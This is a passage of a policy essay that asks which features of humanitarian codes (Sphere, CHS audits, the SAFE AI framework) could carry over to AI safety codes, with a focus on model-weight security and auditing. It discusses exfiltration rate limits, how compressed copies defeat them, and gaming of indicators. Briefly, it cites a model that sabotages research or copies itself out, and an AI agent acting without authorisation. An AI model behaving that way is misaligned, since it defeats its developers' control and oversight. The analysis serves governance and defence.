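The best reason for setting the aid record aside is that humanitarian codes tell agencies how to do well what they already want to do. An aid worker who has the money and the pumps will supply 15 litres of water per person per day. AI codes matter most when a company has to give up something it wants, such as a model it has spent heavily on. Nothing in Sphere tells an agency to stay out of a disaster. MSF's French section left the camps near Goma, but no code required it to, and the agencies that stayed broke no code by staying. Aid failures are also frequent enough to learn from, since deaths in a camp can be counted every day, while the worst AI failure might happen only once.

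This argument is right about restraint. No voluntary code in the humanitarian record made an organisation give up something very valuable to it, so we cannot judge from that record whether companies will keep the promise they made in Seoul. In the nuclear industry, INPO did persuade owners to make that kind of sacrifice by shutting plants. Nuclear operators also face a kind of accident too rare to learn from directly, so they study lesser events, such as unplanned shutdowns.

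The argument applies much less to what the aid record shows about signing, self-assessment and disclosure. Those findings concern how organisations describe themselves to people who can reward or embarrass them, and the kind of organisation makes little difference. Agencies that scored themselves gave higher marks than auditors gave to other agencies, and Oxfam told its regulator less than it knew. An AI company with investors to reassure has at least as much reason to do the same. The chemical companies were profit-making businesses with public emissions data, yet those that signed the code cut their pollution no faster than those that did not.

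## Which design features are likely to carry over to AI codes?

A design feature of the humanitarian standards can carry over to AI codes if whatever made it work in aid is also present in AI. This section tests eight features in this way. AI already has something similar to each of them, and each leads to a prediction that somebody could check by about 2030. The predictions are about what companies will do and publish, because the evidence on outcomes in aid is too weak to forecast how many people an AI code would protect.

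### Goals and measures

Sphere's evaluators met aid workers who treated an adaptable figure as a rule. That is moderate evidence for **separating standards from indicators**, although nobody has tested whether a clearer separation in the text changes what people do. The closest AI counterpart is from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level has a one-sentence goal and a list of measures for meeting it, drawn up partly from interviews with 32 experts. At level 3, for example, the goal is a system that can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. RAND calls the lists a rough tool and accepts that a company may reach the same goal with different measures, which is how Sphere meant its indicators to work.

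Separating goals from measures helps only if somebody can tell whether the goal has been met without looking at the measures. An aid worker can ask families whether they have enough water, but a company may not know for months that a thief has copied its model. Most companies reporting under such a code will therefore probably list the precautions they have taken, and few will name the attackers they expect to stop. This prediction will be wrong if most public reports name the attackers by 2030.

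**A few well-defined indicators** should work better than many loose ones. There is strong evidence that Sphere's definitions were loose, but none that tighter ones led to better aid. In AI, vague wording was one reason the two scorers of the White House commitments often disagreed. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment include its goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it.

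Good definitions are hard to write for AI because the two obvious kinds of indicator, procedures and performance targets, have opposite faults. Schiff (2026) explains the problem in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, a review that draws on more than 500 AI standards. Auditors can easily check whether a company followed a procedure, but the company may follow it only on paper. A performance target lets the company choose its own method, but auditors may struggle to verify the result and companies may game it. If the drafters of a code define each indicator before anyone scores it, two independent scorers should agree on at least 90% of their first decisions. Agreement no better than Wang and colleagues' result would mean that the difficulty comes from AI itself rather than the drafting.

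### Protecting model weights, in Sphere's form

Nearly every AI code contains some form of the principle "Protect model weights from theft." A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. The example below shows how Sphere might write this principle. The key actions come from RAND's lists, and the minimums are illustrations.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
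| Standard | No outsider or employee can steal a usable copy of a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. |
| Key actions | Find every copy of the weights and move them all to a few guarded systems. Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. Limit in hardware how fast data can leave those systems. Pay outsiders to try to steal the weights. |
| Indicator 1 | Share of all copies that are on the company's register and in a guarded system, counted every three months. Minimum: 100%. |
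| Indicator 2 | Days a thief would need to take out a usable copy at the fastest rate the hardware allows, divided by the days the company needed to stop its latest simulated theft. Minimum: 10. |
| Indicator 3 | Share of serious faults found in the latest outside theft test, held within the past year, that the company fixed within 90 days. Minimum: 100%. |
| Guidance note | Base indicator 2 on the smallest copy worth stealing. Where the model's normal output is nearly as large as the model, a speed limit will not work and the company needs other controls. Models that anyone can already download are exempt. A company that misses a minimum tells its auditor and regulator, and keeps the model off the system in question until it has closed the gap. |

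For the second indicator, suppose a model takes up two terabytes (two trillion bytes) and the hardware limits outgoing data to one million bytes a second. Copying it out would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. If the company took two days to stop a simulated theft, the ratio of copying time to response time is about 11.6, and the company passes. But thieves may accept a compressed copy that works slightly less well. A copy a quarter of the size would take under six days to remove, so the ratio drops to 2.9 and the company fails.

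*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The draft includes a hardware limit on outgoing data, but the company sets the limit according to its own view of the threat and decides how often to test for leaks. This is partly because the draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, which has blanks for each organisation to fill in. NIST is now working on its own adaptation of the catalogue for AI systems, including model weights. The draft does set some firm numbers for equipment, such as at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, but it sets none for how long a theft would take, which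 matters more.

Experts might not agree on a figure yet. RAND's interviewees disagreed about speed limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to normal work. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. If drafters followed Sphere and set minimums only where experts agree, an AI code would leave out a limit on how many people have access for now, and perhaps the figure of 10 in the second indicator too.

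An auditor could score the draft on the scale from 0 to 4 that HQAI uses for aid agencies, where 3 means full conformity. Suppose the company has already scored itself:

| Indicator | What the company reports | Its score | What the auditor finds | Auditor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies | All ten copies are on the register | 3 | An eleventh copy, which a research team made for an experiment and forgot | 1 |
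| 2. Time to steal | 23 days, against two days to stop a theft | 3 | Under six days for a compressed copy | 2 |
| 3. Outside test | Testers found four serious faults, and the company fixed all of them in time | 3 | The company did not let the testers try to trick its staff | 2 |

The score for the whole standard should be the lowest of the three, which is 1, rather than the auditor's average of about 1.7. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warns that spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. HQAI can still certify an aid agency with a score of 1. That is reasonable for an imperfect complaints system, which still helps some of the people who use it, but much less so for a forgotten copy of a dangerous model. An AI code would therefore need a stricter pass mark than the CHS.

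A company can do well on each of these indicators by box-ticking. It can reach 100% on the first by not looking for stray copies, so the auditor has to search for them independently. It can do well on the second by running drills that staff know about in advance, and on the third by hiring lenient testers, because a test that finds nothing produces no faults to fix. A better version would let the auditor choose the testers and the date.

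Existing wording is easier to satisfy than this. Wang and colleagues took three indicators on weights from the White House text: a company has security practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to "relevant" staff. A company could meet the first with a one-page policy, and the third by deciding that most of its engineers are relevant. One developer promises in its safety framework to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 0% on whether its containment thresholds were quantitative.

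### Who checks, and who asks for the check

The main argument for **requiring an outside audit** is that the auditor in the example found things the company had missed or left out. Aid agencies gave themselves high marks, but auditors had scored different agencies, so this is only moderate evidence that self-assessment inflates scores. The evidence that audits make organisations improve is weaker.

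*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the first, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for every leading developer and the second, soon, for those closest to the frontier. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know how little an auditor can currently see.

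Outside auditing can carry over only if AI companies can't choose a lenient auditor. Aid agencies don't have that choice because HQAI is the only approved auditor, but AI companies pick their own assessors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

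If the condition holds, companies will score themselves higher than outside auditors score them in the same year. The gap will be widest on how companies handle complaints and reports from outsiders, as it was for aid agencies, because companies can test a model's abilities themselves, but only the person who sent a warning knows whether anyone acted on it. The first prediction is wrong if the gap is less than 10% across the first ten pairs of scores, and the second is wrong if the gap is wider on some other subject.

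Voluntary audits also need someone to ask for them. In aid, **requests from funders** seem to have led agencies to get audited, but the evidence is only moderate because nobody has compared agencies before and after a donor's demand. AI developers have no donors, but governments buy a great deal of software, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, with the strictest for health and defence. They also recommend that governments require their suppliers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits too.

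This works only if the buyer is too valuable to lose and refuses to accept a self-assessment. Irish Aid accepts a self-assessment that is still in progress, and a government in a hurry to buy AI could be just as lenient. If one large government does insist on an audit, developers that sell to it will probably get one within a year or so, and most other developers will not. If the others get audited at the same rate, developers are responding to something besides the buyer's requirement, perhaps concern for their reputation or fear of lawsuits.

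### Shared records and trained staff

**Sharing misconduct records** has the best evidence of any feature of the aid standards. Agencies have rejected job applications under the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, which is strong evidence that organisations changed their behaviour, though not that abuse fell.

AI companies have joined forums for sharing information without always sharing much. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories of the White House commitments belonged to one. For seven, they found public evidence that the forum shared information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement to give the government non-public information. Some companies may have shared more in private.

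The aid scheme works because employers ask two fixed questions at a fixed point, before making a job offer. In an AI version, buyers could ask before signing a contract whether the model, or an earlier version of it, has acted outside its permissions in the past year, and whether the company is investigating such a case now. The questions have to cover earlier versions because developers change their models constantly, whereas a job candidate is the same person in a new job. Companies would also need to know that an honest answer will not become the main evidence against them in a lawsuit. If both conditions hold, the scheme should produce more incident reports in its first two years than a forum whose members have only a general duty to share. The number of reports will also rise at first, which would be a sign that companies are using the scheme rather than that safety is worsening.

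The evidence for **training the people who do the work** is weaker, and consists mainly of reports from the few aid workers who took Sphere's courses. RAND expects companies to give all employees regular security training from security level 2 upwards, and from level 3 to make sure they know that the company monitors how they use the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues also involved about 100 technical specialists in the drafting, including engineers from the leading developers. Sphere had won agencies over by involving them in the drafting too.

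Training carries over only if the people trained can stop or at least delay the work. It also assumes that people do the work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and they count a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat. A course for engineers will cover a shrinking share of the work at such a company. In the meantime, knowledge of AI codes will probably follow the pattern in aid, where head office staff knew Sphere better than staff at project sites. A survey of signatory companies should find that policy staff are at least 15 percentage points more likely to know the code than the engineers who train and test models.

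### Revision, funding and a starting point

The evidence for **fixing a revision schedule and securing funding** is strong, because the long gaps between Sphere's editions and its dependence on American money are documented. Going out of date is a bigger problem for AI codes than it was for Sphere, though funding is a smaller one. Schiff recommends "living" standards that drafters update continuously, with small teams that can respond quickly to changes in the technology. He also describes a field with hundreds of overlapping standards, whereas aid agencies were worried about having nine handbooks.

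Standards that are revised regularly need auditors who can keep up with each version, and funding that the companies under audit can't withdraw. The funding may be harder to secure, since AI companies are the obvious source. If a code uses a model's power to decide whether it is covered, and has no fixed date for revision, within two years it will cover either none of the models on sale or nearly all of them. The White House text of July 2023 came to cover nearly all of them.

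The last feature, **recording a baseline before the code starts**, takes the least effort and is the one drafters most often forget. The Columbia team's inability to measure Sphere's effect is strong evidence that codes need a baseline. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed anything. Six months is too late to show this, because a company that changed its practices in the first month would report the new ones as its starting point.

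The baseline also has to measure something that a code could improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, but leaks by people with permission to use a model probably do not count as theft. A count of thefts that starts at zero cannot fall, so it could not be used to show that a code had helped. RAND's security levels would be a better starting point, but outsiders don't know where companies stand on them. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, but admitted that nobody had stated this publicly.

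Companies will agree to a baseline record of their current practices only if they can provide it in confidence. Signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors a month before they set their internal standards, so the auditors could use that month to record what each company already does. If they don't, no study published by 2030 will be able to separate the accord's effect from everything else that changed in those years.

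### SAFE AI, a standard for AI in aid

Aid organisations already use AI to help decide who receives assistance, and some have started to write a standard for it. The Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI) is for agencies that use AI, not the companies that build it. Its developers are CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises; the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The British government funded it.

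Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, as McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve had announced that March in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*. According to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, version 1.2 replaced it in August. Three months between versions is much shorter than Sphere's seven years, though it is too soon to know whether the pace will last.

McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, ask an agency to put each use of AI into one of three tiers:

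| Tier | Kind of use | Typical time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse, such as a summary of notes | 1 to 2 days |
| 2 | Influences priorities or targeting, with a person still in charge | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3 | Directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | Varies, and continues |

The agency records its decisions on a "Transparency Card", which it publishes before it starts using the system.

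SAFE AI borrows heavily from the humanitarian standards. It is based on the principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence, and is meant to fit the CHS. Under SAFE AI, people affected by an AI system have a right to know about it and to contest its decisions, even if they never use it. The team also consulted such people earlier than Sphere did. In December 2024, 193 people took part in focus groups in Kakuma refugee camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya.

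McElhinney and colleagues also include several of the eight features. Agencies must document how a system performs before they deploy it, which gives them a baseline. They need a plan for incidents, which include an AI agent taking an action nobody authorised. An agency that has recorded no incidents after a long period should ask whether its reporting works. Donors can ask for evidence at five points, from the first proposal to monitoring, and are told to check whether safeguards work in practice rather than whether the paperwork is complete. The warning signs listed include caseworkers who keep overriding the system.

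SAFE AI drops the part of Sphere that people remember best, the minimum quantities. Its fixed numbers are about timing. An agency must formally reassess a heavily used or public-facing system in the top two tiers at least every three months, and have people review the output of generative systems every month. SAFE AI leaves performance thresholds to be "agreed". It also offers no certificate.

The larger omission is outside checking. McElhinney and colleagues insist that SAFE AI is not a self-assessment, because in a self-assessment an organisation defines for itself what good looks like. But under the CHS, agencies assess themselves against a text someone else wrote, and they still seem to score themselves generously. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, agencies using SAFE AI also monitor themselves and approve their own systems. They plan an independent audit body for a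 second phase, free for organisations in poorer countries, but it needs new investment, and CDAC Network still calls it "the next step". Sphere's founders also planned checks, which were never introduced.

The published card may be a partial substitute, since outsiders can read it and compare agencies. CHS self-assessments produced nothing as public. But donors will probably decide whether agencies publish the card, and pooled funds, which matter most to local groups, have no conditions about AI. Unless that changes, most agencies that use SAFE AI will fill in the card and keep it private.

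Agencies also depend on the companies that supply their AI. In *SAFE AI Framework*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues point out that the contract determines much of what anyone can later inspect. They want agencies to secure a right to audit, notice of changes to the model, and a way to leave the contract. A large AI company may not negotiate such terms with small charities. Several agencies buying together might have more success, and so might a donor that wrote the terms into its grants.

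### What probably does not carry over

**Fixed numerical thresholds** are the feature least likely to carry over to AI codes, at least when they describe what a model can do. A figure for a model's size or power can be out of date within months, whereas a person's need for water changes little. Schiff notes that even the technical standards on testing AI for bias and robustness often don't set precise thresholds. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly.

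Numerical standards still deserve consideration because they let outsiders see a shortfall. Nobody could have measured the gap in the Tanzanian ration against a promise of "adequate food". If a number is wrong, critics can also correct it. Companies that want to avoid scrutiny have an incentive to argue that their technology changes too fast for numbers.

Some numerical standards would still make sense if models were ten times larger. These include ratios, such as the time a thief needs compared with the time the company needs to stop him, and numbers about conduct, such as the EU Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious breach. Drafters who say that a field is too young for numbers should have to explain why it is too young for these kinds.

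**Permission to fall short** is a second feature that drafters should not copy. Sphere can allow it because eight litres of water are much better than none. A company that can't yet protect a dangerous model can wait without depriving anyone of a basic need. The argument against such strictness is that companies will not sign a code that might stop them while their rivals carry on. Thiergart and colleagues seem to accept this. They want companies to be able to switch on the highest level of security within six months of deciding to, but they leave that decision to the company. A code on those terms will attract more signatures, but it leaves out the obligation to hold back, the hardest part of what companies promised in Seoul.

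Three-year certificates suit aid agencies better than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. That would be expensive, and they accept that auditors can examine things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at longer intervals. An aid-style certificate could still cover those, but it should not cover the model itself, which the company may have replaced by the time the certificate is issued.
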